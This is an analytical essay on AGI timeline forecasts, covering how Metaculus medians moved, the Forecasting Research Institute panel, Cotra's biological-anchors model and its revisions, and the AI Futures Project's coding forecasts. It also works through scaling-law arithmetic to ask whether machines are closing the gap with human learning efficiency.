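The question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), whose author gives only a first name. It originally had a more ambitious title. As Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, it defined AGI as a single system that can do four things, all supposedly easy for a typical college-educated person:

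- Reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of ambiguous sentences that take common sense to interpret.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
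- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of "less than 100 hours of real-time play".

The system must also be "unified" enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during the game, so a combination of four specialist programs would not qualify. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers credibly state that an existing system could pass. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote.

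The SAT test limits training on SAT exams but allows any amount of training on other mathematics problems. The Atari test is therefore the only one of the four that really limits practice. The game *Montezuma's Revenge* is hard for a machine to learn by trial and error because a player must get past many traps before scoring any points.

But 100 hours is a generous limit, 300 times the play allowed in AI Impacts' 20-minute Atari milestone. Like that milestone, the question doesn't specify what the system may have read or practised beforehand. A machine could therefore pass this test and still learn much more slowly than a person.

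### How the median moved

The first median forecast on Metaculus was 2055, according to Alexander. It dropped to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, then forecasters raised it by about 15 years for what he calls "approximately no reason". It was still high in early 2021 and fell steeply again around April 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then had little effect on it. By July 2023 the median was January 2026, according to Lifeboat's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023).

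| When the forecast stood | Median date | 25% to 75% range | Wait to the median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 2055 | – | 35 years | Alexander |
| 2020, after GPT-3 | 2033 | – | 13 years | Alexander |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – | 2.5 years | Lifeboat |
| February 2025 | October 2027 | December 2025 to March 2032 | 2.7 years | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 | 1.8 years | Metaculus |
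| August 2025 | April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 | 1.6 years | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | – | 2.0 years | Anthony |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 | 2.0 years | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | – | 2.1 years | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 | 0.9 years | Metaculus |

Most of the forecasters who commented on the 2022 drop attributed it to Google. In April, the company published a paper on PaLM, a language model built much like GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. One forecaster wrote that Google could now turn its money into "smarter and smarter AIs in an almost fully automatic manner". Another said the results confirmed a scaling law that earlier papers had only made plausible. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In May, Google's sister company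 DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

PaLM showed that more computing power still improved performance, and Gato showed that one network could perform many different tasks. Neither result was evidence that machines had begun to learn from less data. A forecaster could reasonably bring the date forward because of either result without thinking that sample efficiency had improved.

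The timing of a change can also be misleading. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said in the same discussion that people often revise their dates because they have rethought the arguments, and that a prominent release merely prompts them to do so. He had not forecast on the question for two years before returning to it in April and May 2022.

Forecasters' more recent reasons are less informative. In October 2025 the question listed "key factors" that users could vote on. The top two were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna, which is presumably a joke. Serious suggestions, such as AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps or delays in connecting data centres to the grid, had one vote or none. None of the factors concerned learning from less data.

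Forecasters became, if anything, more hopeful between August 2025 and June 2026. The median moved 14 months later, but the passage of time alone would have moved it further. If we spread the probability evenly between the August quartiles, about a third of the total lay before 20 June 2026. Removing that third and rescaling the rest gives a median around the middle of 2029, a year later than the actual median that June.

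The latest change, between late July and late October 2026, instead moved the median almost a year earlier, to 3 September 2027. By then a quarter of the probability was on dates before 23 September 2026, which was already a month in the past. A past date can still be correct, because the resolution date is the day when a system's abilities first become public, even if the judges decide later that it qualifies. Some forecasters may think that a qualifying system already exists, and others may not have updated their forecasts.

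Metaculus also has a harder question about "general AI". Its tests include answering expert-level questions on any subject, passing programming interviews and assembling a Lego set. Alexander found that the two medians had moved more or less together up to 2023, which suggested to him that they reflected AI progress in general rather than the particular tests. But between October 2025 and June 2026, the weakly general median moved eight months later, while the general one moved four months earlier, from June 2033 to February 2033. Part of this divergence is mechanical, because the weakly general forecast had put more probability on the months that had just passed. By October 2026, the general median was November 2030.

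The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises the change on both questions as a shift from 50 years away to five. For the weakly general question, the recorded forecasts were 35 years away in 2020 and about two in 2025. The change is very large by either measure, but these are forecasts for passing all four tests.

### Which test sets the date

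The question resolves only when one system has passed all four tests, so the date depends on the test that takes longest to pass. The probability that a system will have passed all four by a given year can't be higher than the probability that one will have passed the Atari test by then. A consistent forecaster's median date for the Atari test therefore can't be later than their median for the whole question, but it could be years earlier.

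The combined date can be later than the date for any of the individual tests. If a forecaster gives each of the four tests an 80% chance of being passed by 2028 and treats them as independent, the chance that all four will be passed by then is 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%. The median date for passing all four is therefore after 2028, even though the median for each test is before it. In practice the tests are not independent, because a breakthrough that helps with one will often help with the others, so the real effect is smaller.

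Two forecasters could both give 2028 for different reasons. One might think that only the Atari test remains, while the other expects a machine to learn the game in 2026 but doubts that any system will satisfy the judges of the Turing test before 2028. If a laboratory announced tomorrow that its system had learned the game in 50 hours, the first would switch to a much earlier date and the second would hardly change their forecast. We can't tell from the median of a large crowd which kind of forecaster is more common.

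People who have followed the question disagree in just this way. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on AI agents that use a computer, treats the other three tests as long since passed and blames the Atari requirement for keeping the question open. On Manifold, a prediction market where users bet mostly with play money, a trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* bet against, citing both *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. (When that market opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025.)

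In 2022 TemetNosce, one of the top 100 forecasters on Metaculus, thought a capable system was likely within the decade but was less sure that anyone would put one through all the tests or make the required statement. If he is right, the date depends partly on whether a company chooses to have its best model play a game from 1984, a choice unrelated to how fast machines learn.

### Questions about learning itself

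A few questions isolate the learning test, but far fewer people answer them. The most direct is Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), which cuts the time allowed from 100 hours to less than 30 minutes. It had 59 forecasters and a median of June 2025 in March 2025, and 62 forecasters and a median of 29 April 2026 by early November. The median had moved ten months later in about eight months, and on both dates it was less than six months away.

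These dates suggest that the Atari test is not what delays the forecast for the larger question. In late 2025 the 62 forecasters expected a machine that could learn the game in 30 minutes to arrive about a year and a half before the larger crowd expected one to pass all four tests, which allow 100 hours for the game. If the larger crowd agreed with them about the game, it must have expected some other test, or the unified clause, to take longer.

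But the larger crowd may not have agreed. The two groups differ greatly in size, and "learn to play" could be an easier standard than exploring all 24 rooms. The smaller group has so few forecasters that a few forgotten predictions could also keep its median too early. The comparison is still the best available evidence on how the Atari test relates to the combined date, and it counts somewhat against treating that date as a forecast of efficient learning.

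An older Metaculus question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge* (2017), attracted 90 forecasters, and its last estimate was June 2019. Yet when the four-test question opened in January 2020, its first median was 2055. If the two questions had similar standards for the game, forecasters in 2020 must have expected another test on the list, most likely the Turing test, to take decades. The fall from 2055 would then largely reflect changed views on conversation and common sense.

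Other Metaculus questions are about whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar game while playing it. *When will an AI agent be able to win Portal 2* (2024) requires the agent to win, on its first run, a puzzle game that introduces its rules as it goes along. In October 2025 the question had 18 forecasters and a median of July 2029, with a quarter of the probability after April 2033. Another is about reaching the main ending of *The Talos Principle*, also a puzzle game, without being told that this is the goal. Between October and early November 2025, its median moved from December 2033 to July 2036. It had only seven forecasters, so one or two people could have caused the whole change.

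Many more people, 755 by October 2026, have forecast the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples from which the solver must infer a rule, so the benchmark tests a form of in-context learning. The median forecast for the best score before 2027 was 96.5%, with a range from 94.4% to 98.3%. However, like several of the survey milestones, the benchmark doesn't limit training on similar puzzles beforehand.

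The answers to Manifold's questions about new games depend heavily on such details. *Will an AI be able to play a type of video game* is about whether a system can play a type of game it was not trained on. One user called this "surely AGI-hard". But according to a clarification in the discussion, one new type of game would be enough, so a system that could play *Civilization* but got stuck in *StarCraft* would count if it had trained on neither.

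Another Manifold market compares AI with an "amateur human" at playing unfamiliar games in 2028. Programmers get only days to connect the system to a game, which leaves little time for training on it. One account, run by three AI agents, put the chance of success at 30 to 40% and offered to bet against it at 46%. Traders still disagreed about whether the "amateur human" meant a child of seven or an adult with thousands of hours of practice at similar games, two people who differ mostly in how much they have already learned.

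All of these are questions about games and puzzles that take hours at most. None of them tests continual learning.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same panel, called LEAP, which includes AI experts and superforecasters (people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments). The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts.

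The panel's definition of AGI requires a system to handle a much wider range of work than either Metaculus question does. In every primarily non-physical occupation, the system must outperform the top 10% of professionals on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they perform. The standard is people's performance in 2025. Running the trained system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

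According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Those years assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than ordinary medians. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, a 50% conditional chance by 2050 is a 40% chance overall. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. If the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065, that happens around 2057, about seven years after the headline date. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.

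The gap between this and the Metaculus date of 2030 for general AI is more than 25 years. Much of it must come from the definitions, because passing a fixed set of tests is a smaller achievement than outperforming leading professionals in every office occupation. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition. Forecasts with no definition are even harder to compare. Lee's example is "AGI 2027", a prediction the investor Nathan Benaich made in October 2026 without specifying what would count as AGI.

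Like the definition of HLMI, the panel's definition sets no limit on training data. Efficient learning matters only indirectly, where an occupation's tasks include learning something new. A system can fail some of those tasks and still meet the 90% threshold.

The same survey included a question about METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a skilled person. The experts expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. A person might well have to learn something new during a task that long, but the measure doesn't limit how much similar work the system was trained on.

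## Forecasts calculated from models of computing and data

A calculated forecast has explicit assumptions, so readers can change one and see how far the date moves. Survey answers and medians from forecasting platforms don't show what the forecasters assumed about learning. The best-known calculated forecast is in a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Her median date was about 2050, and it depended heavily on how efficiently she assumed machines would learn.

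### Biological anchors, step by step

Cotra's report forecasts transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the report estimates how much computation it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020, and the year in which a developer could afford that much. It counts computation in single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication.

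To answer the first question, Cotra treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimates the cost of training something comparable. The calculation to which she gives the most weight has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations the brain performs in a second, and assume that the model needs about as many to process what a person would take in during that second. For a language model, one such "subjective second" covers three or four words.
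2. Work out how many parameters a network of that power would have, going by the ratio in existing networks.
3. Estimate how many data points a network of that size needs. Cotra used a 2020 finding that data requirements grow as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a network 10 times larger needs 6.3 times as much data.
4. Multiply by the effective horizon length, which is how much experience the model must process before it can tell whether a change to its parameters helped.

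The last step matters most. A model that predicts text gets feedback at almost every word, but one learning to run a company might wait a year to learn whether a decision was good. If each data point takes a year, training takes about 30 million times as much computation as it would with one-second feedback. Cotra considered the right length for this wait, called the horizon, the largest uncertainty in her report. She used three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years.

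Her lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons, on the assumption that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the brainpower of a nematode worm. The genome anchor is the computation needed to train a model that has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, but learns over long horizons.

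Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these trends would make affordable computation grow about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold about every 2.6 years.

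The table applies that rate to the gaps between the anchors to calculate the delays. These delays do not account for her ceilings on spending and hardware improvement, so they are too short for the anchors that require the most computation.

| Anchor | Median operations needed | Cotra's weight | Delay after the lifetime anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | – |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 10 years |
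| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 13 years |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 17 years |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 23 years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 33 years |

She reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all these figures are far too low. The weighted result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

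### What the lifetime anchor assumes

Only the lifetime anchor assumes that machines can learn about as efficiently as people, and it gives the earliest date for transformative AI. That date is about 17 years earlier than the one from the medium-horizon anchor under the same assumptions about prices and budgets.

Cotra gave this hypothesis a weight of only 5%, partly because engineered devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The hypothesis also implied a substantial chance that a training run as large as the one for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing *StarCraft II*, would already have been enough.

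Her figure may also overestimate the computation in a human upbringing. Epoch AI gives the anchor as roughly 10^27 operations before the final adjustments, or 10^18 a second over 32 years (about a billion seconds). A commenter on Cotra's later update puts the brain at 10^14 a second, so a 30-year education would take about 10^23. The higher figure probably already includes an allowance for machines being less efficient than brains. On the commenter's estimate, OpenAI had used more computation than a human upbringing on GPT-3 by 2020 (about 3 × 10^23), and Google used 25 times as much as an upbringing on PaLM in 2022. Neither model had the abilities of a thirty-year-old. If that estimate is right, machines trained with the methods of those years clearly learned less efficiently than people.

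This is efficiency in computation, though, and the report's subject is efficiency in data. A learner can be efficient in one but not the other, and Cotra's model measures only total computation. At 10^14 operations a second and 2,000 words an hour, a brain performs about 2 × 10^14 operations for each word it takes in. GPT-3 was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, with about 10^12 operations for each. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with language, but a learner that does a hundred times more computation on each word might well need fewer words.

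### Cotra's revisions

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised the probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the probability by 2050 at 60%.

She wrote that she had seen little evidence for efficient learning, and she moved her date earlier because she no longer thought it was necessary.

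In 2020 she had seen efficient learning as the main example of a skill that might need a long horizon. To teach a model to master new skills, a developer might have to let it practise on many of them, such as a hard video game or an unfamiliar kind of mathematics. Each attempt to learn a skill would then be a single data point, and might last as long as a person takes to learn it. By 2022 she thought the first transformative models might not need this ability. A model that wrote code and ran machine learning experiments, tasks close to its training data, might speed up AI research so much that researchers would soon develop efficient learners too.

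Her list of reasons is long, and only some of them concern learning.

| Reason for the 2022 revision | Effect on the date | Does it concern learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough to transform the world | Earlier | Indirectly, since the model has less to learn |
| The first transformative models may not need to learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | Yes |
| A scaled-up language model, with feedback every second or so, deserves its own anchor | Earlier | Yes |
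| Profits and AI assistance could speed up research | Earlier | No |
| Deep learning had kept improving with scale | Slightly earlier | No |
| Some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted | Earlier | No |
| Computing in 2020 was nearly ten times cheaper than she had assumed | Earlier | No |
| A network of a given size needs more data than she had assumed | Later | Yes |
| Companies had been slow to turn language models into products | Later | No |

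Correcting the computing prices is simple arithmetic, and at the growth rate above, that correction by itself shifts the forecast by about two and a half years.

The point about data comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that to make the best use of a given amount of computing, training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, rather than to its 0.8 power. Cotra's median model already needed 22 trillion data points, and a commenter compared that with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens of public text. Several readers were puzzled that a more efficient way of training could make the date later. This happens only because Cotra fixes the size of the network by analogy with the brain and then calculates how much data it needs. One reader argued that the analogy fails because an animal cannot double its experience without living twice as long, so evolution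 may have produced larger brains than a machine with plenty of text would need. On this argument, a smaller network trained on far more text could reach human performance sooner, while learning even less efficiently than Cotra had imagined.

Cotra also described results that would change her mind. One was a model that, after training on several video games, could learn a new one decently in a few hours. Another was a model that did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. The BabyLM contest was later designed to test something close to this.

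She has since moved her dates again, without rerunning the model. In a later exchange about the forecasts of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, her answers implied a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. The 2020 model had given about 5% by 2028 and 9 to 11% by the later dates. The move from 2040 to 2031 or 2032 overstates how much her forecast changed, because the new milestone was considerably weaker than transformative AI. She also said that she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers with more hands-on experience, so her estimate is not independent of theirs.

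In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. Another of her predictions was much more closely related to learning. She was about 80% confident that, by the same date, no AI would win as often as a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a new and complicated card game. The AI could take time to learn the game, as a person would, but it could not be pre-trained on guides to the game or specially tuned for it.

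A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative. In January, her median forecast for METR's time horizon at 50% success had been 24 hours by December. She now guessed more than 100 hours. She left the 10% for automated research unchanged and did not indicate that her view of the card game had changed. Elsewhere on Planned Obsolescence, she remarks that someone who expects powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median wait just by changing the definition.

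### Why the first date was too late

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Cotra got the difficult parts of her model right, but that one neglected input made her forecast date wrong. She had expected better algorithms to increase what a given amount of computation could achieve by about 30% a year. Estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the increase at 200% a year, a tripling.

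Cotra's main source was a study of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match its performance with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on narrow benchmarks would overstate progress towards a transformative model. Later research suggested instead that gains were faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's. She had acknowledged spending little time on this estimate.

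Astral Codex Ten estimates that actual growth from algorithms, spending, prices and longer training runs combined was 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra expected. (Her figure is higher than the 2.5-fold rate used earlier, presumably because she expected spending to rise faster before 2025.) At 10.7-fold a year, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, developers would have passed the lifetime anchor around the end of 2024, and would pass the short-horizon anchor in late 2028 and the medium-horizon anchor in early 2031.

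In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI that helps to improve AI, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In a published recalculation from 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's growth figures into Davidson's version and got 2030.

Threefold algorithmic progress is a saving in computation, so it does not show that machines are catching up with people as learners. The Chinchilla result, for example, reduced the computation needed for training by giving smaller networks more text, so it counts as algorithmic progress even though the networks needed more data. If training runs have now passed the lifetime anchor's 10^28 operations and no system has yet had an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's, that is, if anything, evidence against the assumption that machines learn with as little computation as people.

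The model also does little to account for a new kind of learning algorithm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. An algorithm that learned from a thousandth of the data would be one such method. Astral Codex Ten concludes that he was right to expect an earlier date, but that existing methods, rather than new ones, have brought it closer so far.

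### Forecasts of automated coding

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, calculates dates mainly for a narrower milestone, the automated coder. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI reaches this milestone when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

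Like HLMI, this milestone sets no limit on training data, and it requires human-like learning only indirectly. Engineers constantly learn unfamiliar code and tools, and a system that could neither do this nor compensate with notes and a long input would be harder to prefer. The group's later milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is more demanding because learning a new field is presumably one of those tasks.

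The group's model originally extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length of task that an automated coder would need to handle. Nobody knows that length, and small disagreements about whether the trend is accelerating produce very different dates. In mid-2026 the forecasters added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

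The simplest version of the uplift method calculates the wait until the milestone as d × log2[(U* − 1)/(U − 1)], where U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift at the milestone, and d is the time in which U − 1 doubles. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of 5 months. That gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which means spring 2028. An uplift of 1.04 today, the lowest figure he considers plausible, would make the wait 44 months, which means early 2030. With the other two values unchanged, these two estimates of how much AI helps programmers today give dates nearly two years apart.

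None of the three numbers describes how much data the system learns from. The full model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data properly would make the dates a little later, at least if developers can't rely on synthetic data. The forecast doesn't address learning efficiency any more directly than this.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
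|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario | – | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| First-quarter update, 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The first entry is for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, which the group's model at the time forecast for December 2028. Lifland set his own date later to allow for mistakes in the model, then moved it later again. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* likewise gives Kokotajlo's forecast for full coding automation as 2029 and Lifland's as the early 2030s. Within three months, both forecasts moved about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project attributes this partly to a new version of METR's measurements and to results from models such as Claude Opus 4.6. By the second-quarter update, the forecasts had moved slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo was encouraged that all three methods gave him nearly the same answer,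 though they all depend on his judgement because he chose the parameters.

The forecasters now give dates that apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed development, the milestone would come later, but that would not make the forecast wrong.

### Could scale alone close the gap?

In all these models, more computation brings more ability. Larger networks also learn more from each word, so a large enough one might need no more text than a person does. Patel considers this possibility in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses is worth one parameter, and leading AI models have about 5 trillion parameters, they would have to be 20 times larger to match the brain.

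The Chinchilla study provides a formula to check this with. It predicts a model's loss L, its average error in predicting text, from its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D it reads:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the error that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never perfectly predictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by having too little data. A, B, a and b are constants fitted to experiments.

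Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b, because at that point shifting money between network size and data would not reduce it further. The parameter penalty, A/N^a, is then b/a times the data penalty, B/D^b, and their sum is (1 + b/a) × B/D^b.

Now let N grow without limit. The parameter penalty disappears, and the data penalty may grow to fill the space it leaves while the loss stays the same. If D′ is the new amount of data, then B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, and therefore

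D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the published exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is about 8.5, so even an infinitely large network would need more than a ninth of the original data. The answer doesn't depend on E, A or B, or on how good the model was to begin with.

The published fit had errors, however. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 using data from the study's charts and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. The table shows how many times less data a larger network would need under each fit, starting from the compute-optimal training run.

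| Parameters multiplied by | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| No limit | 8.5 | 7.1 |

So Patel's "factor of ~10" is slightly too high, and a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would need only four or five times less data. That is a very small reduction compared with a gap in data of 50,000 times or more. For unlimited parameters to reduce the data needed even 1,000-fold, both exponents would have to be about 0.1.

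Patel concludes that people must be on "a different scaling curve altogether". The derivation supports this conclusion for networks trained in the Chinchilla way, but its constants describe one recipe (a type of network, a training method and a mixture of text) and can change. If a better recipe halved B, the data requirement would fall by a factor of 2^(1/b), which is 12 with the original exponent and 6.6 with the corrected one. Making the network infinitely large would save about as much. Commenters on Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that people study carefully ordered material and choose what to look at next, while the Chinchilla models read an unsorted sample of the internet. How much of the human advantage this explains is an open question that cannot be settled with the formula.

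The formula also assumes that the model is trained on each text only once, but a developer with little data and plenty of computing power would train on the same texts many times.

### Pre-training with little data and plenty of computing

Researchers have started to measure what can be gained this way. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how low the loss could go with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens of data. That is about the number of words Patel thinks a person takes in by adulthood.

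Making the network larger and repeating the text eventually worsened its predictions, because it began to memorise the text. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, discouraged this. The best setting was 30 times the usual one, and with it larger networks kept improving. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions helped further. With unlimited computing, the combined methods were projected to reach a loss that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match.

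The researchers trained a single network to imitate the group. It was an eighth of the group's size and kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so most of the gain can be had without running an enormous model. When they applied their methods to further training an existing model on mathematical text, the saving in data was larger, at 17.5 times.

These savings can't be multiplied by the 8.5 from the scaling formula, because the fivefold figure already includes the benefit of ever larger networks. That figure also comes from small experiments. The researchers predict from fitted curves that the advantage will persist with more data, but this is weaker evidence than a training run. Still, the result shows that the ordinary recipe wastes data when data is scarce, as one would expect, since developers tuned it while text was plentiful.

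A commenter on Cotra's update had expected faster progress. In 2022, they predicted that researchers would pick "some very juicy low hanging fruit" within two years, and said they would be surprised if data limits still felt as pressing in 2025. A fivefold saving is a real improvement, but closing even the low end of the gap in words would take a further 10,000-fold saving.

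## Researchers who revised their dates when language models arrived

Cotra and Kokotajlo revised their dates by changing numbers that anyone can inspect. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, revised theirs in 2023 without publishing a model. They gave their views in interviews, talks and blog posts, and in most of these they recalled their earlier dates from memory.

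Bengio and Hinton both came to expect human-level AI within about 20 years. Bengio changed his mind mainly because language models had begun to reason. Hinton gave several reasons, including that people have much less of an advantage over a neural network at learning something new once the network has been pre-trained. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought that language models had not solved the problem of efficient learning.

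### What researchers expected before 2020

Lake, Ullman and two other cognitive scientists stated the older position most clearly in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). They wrote that human learning was richer and more efficient than the best machine learning of the time. They argued that neural networks recognised patterns, while people build models of what causes what.

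One of their examples is a child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game. The child assumes that the figure on the screen wants some things and avoids others, and so learns which objects are good or bad before touching the controls. A network that learns only from the pixels and the score has to find this out by trial and error.

Lake and his co-authors thought such a network lacked several abilities, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, the ability to build causal models, compositionality (making new ideas out of familiar parts), and learning-to-learn (using earlier tasks to learn later ones faster). They gave no date for a machine with these abilities, but they predicted that future neural networks would "look very different" from those of 2016.

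That prediction is hard to score because they left open how networks would acquire the missing structure. Engineers might build it in, or networks might learn it "from previous experience with related tasks". Pre-training on a large part of the internet is arguably an extreme case of the second. In a commentary published with the article, a group at DeepMind accepted most of the list but wanted machines to acquire their own models of the world with as little hand engineering as possible.

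Marcus was less hopeful about neural networks. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) summarises the ten problems he described in *Deep Learning* (2018). The first is that deep learning is "data hungry", while people can learn abstractions in a few trials. He also thought that networks transferred little from one task to another, and that researchers were biased against giving them prior knowledge. These were objections to a method, and he gave no date either.

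Hinton had long been open to the opposite possibility, that the learning rule in artificial networks might be better than the brain's. In the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, an undated interview from his years at Google, he suggested that this might allow a network with a trillion connections to surpass a brain with a thousand trillion. At the time, researchers struggled to train networks with more than about a billion connections.

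### Two results from 2020

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that larger language models need less text than smaller ones to reach a given loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters on data sets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The finding is surprising at first, since a larger network has more parameters to set and one might expect it to need more examples.

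Their formula shows where the saving comes from. With N parameters and a data set of D tokens, the loss L is

L = [(N₀/N)^0.8 + D₀/D]^0.095

where N₀ is about 8.8 × 10^13 and D₀ about 5.4 × 10^13. Two networks have the same loss when the sums inside their brackets are equal.

For a network with 100 million parameters trained on 23 billion tokens, the first term is about 57,000 and the second about 2,300, which means the network is far too small for its data. Increasing it to 1.5 billion parameters cuts the first term to about 6,500, so the second can rise to about 53,000 without changing the loss. The larger network then needs only about a billion tokens, or 22 times less text.

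But in this example, enlarging the network further barely reduces the data it needs. Even an infinitely large network would need about 900 million tokens to reach the same loss. The formula is therefore consistent with the later Chinchilla results that size alone can't make networks learn as efficiently as people. It predicts large data savings only where a network is too small for its data.

Kaplan and his co-authors recommended spending most extra computing power on larger networks. They estimated that ten times as much computation required less than twice as much data, and they expected larger models to be "more sample efficient than current models". This gave researchers a reason to think that larger models might learn efficiently without anyone having to design the ingredients on Lake's list. The Chinchilla study later overturned the advice about data, and developers went on to train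 on trillions of tokens.

Two recent studies add reasons for caution about what these curves can predict. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate the exponent that sets how quickly loss falls with more data. They use two properties of the text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much a longer context helps in guessing the next token. The formula has no adjustable parameters, yet it closely matched training runs on two collections of text. If it also holds for much larger models, making them bigger will not change the exponent, because it depends on the language.

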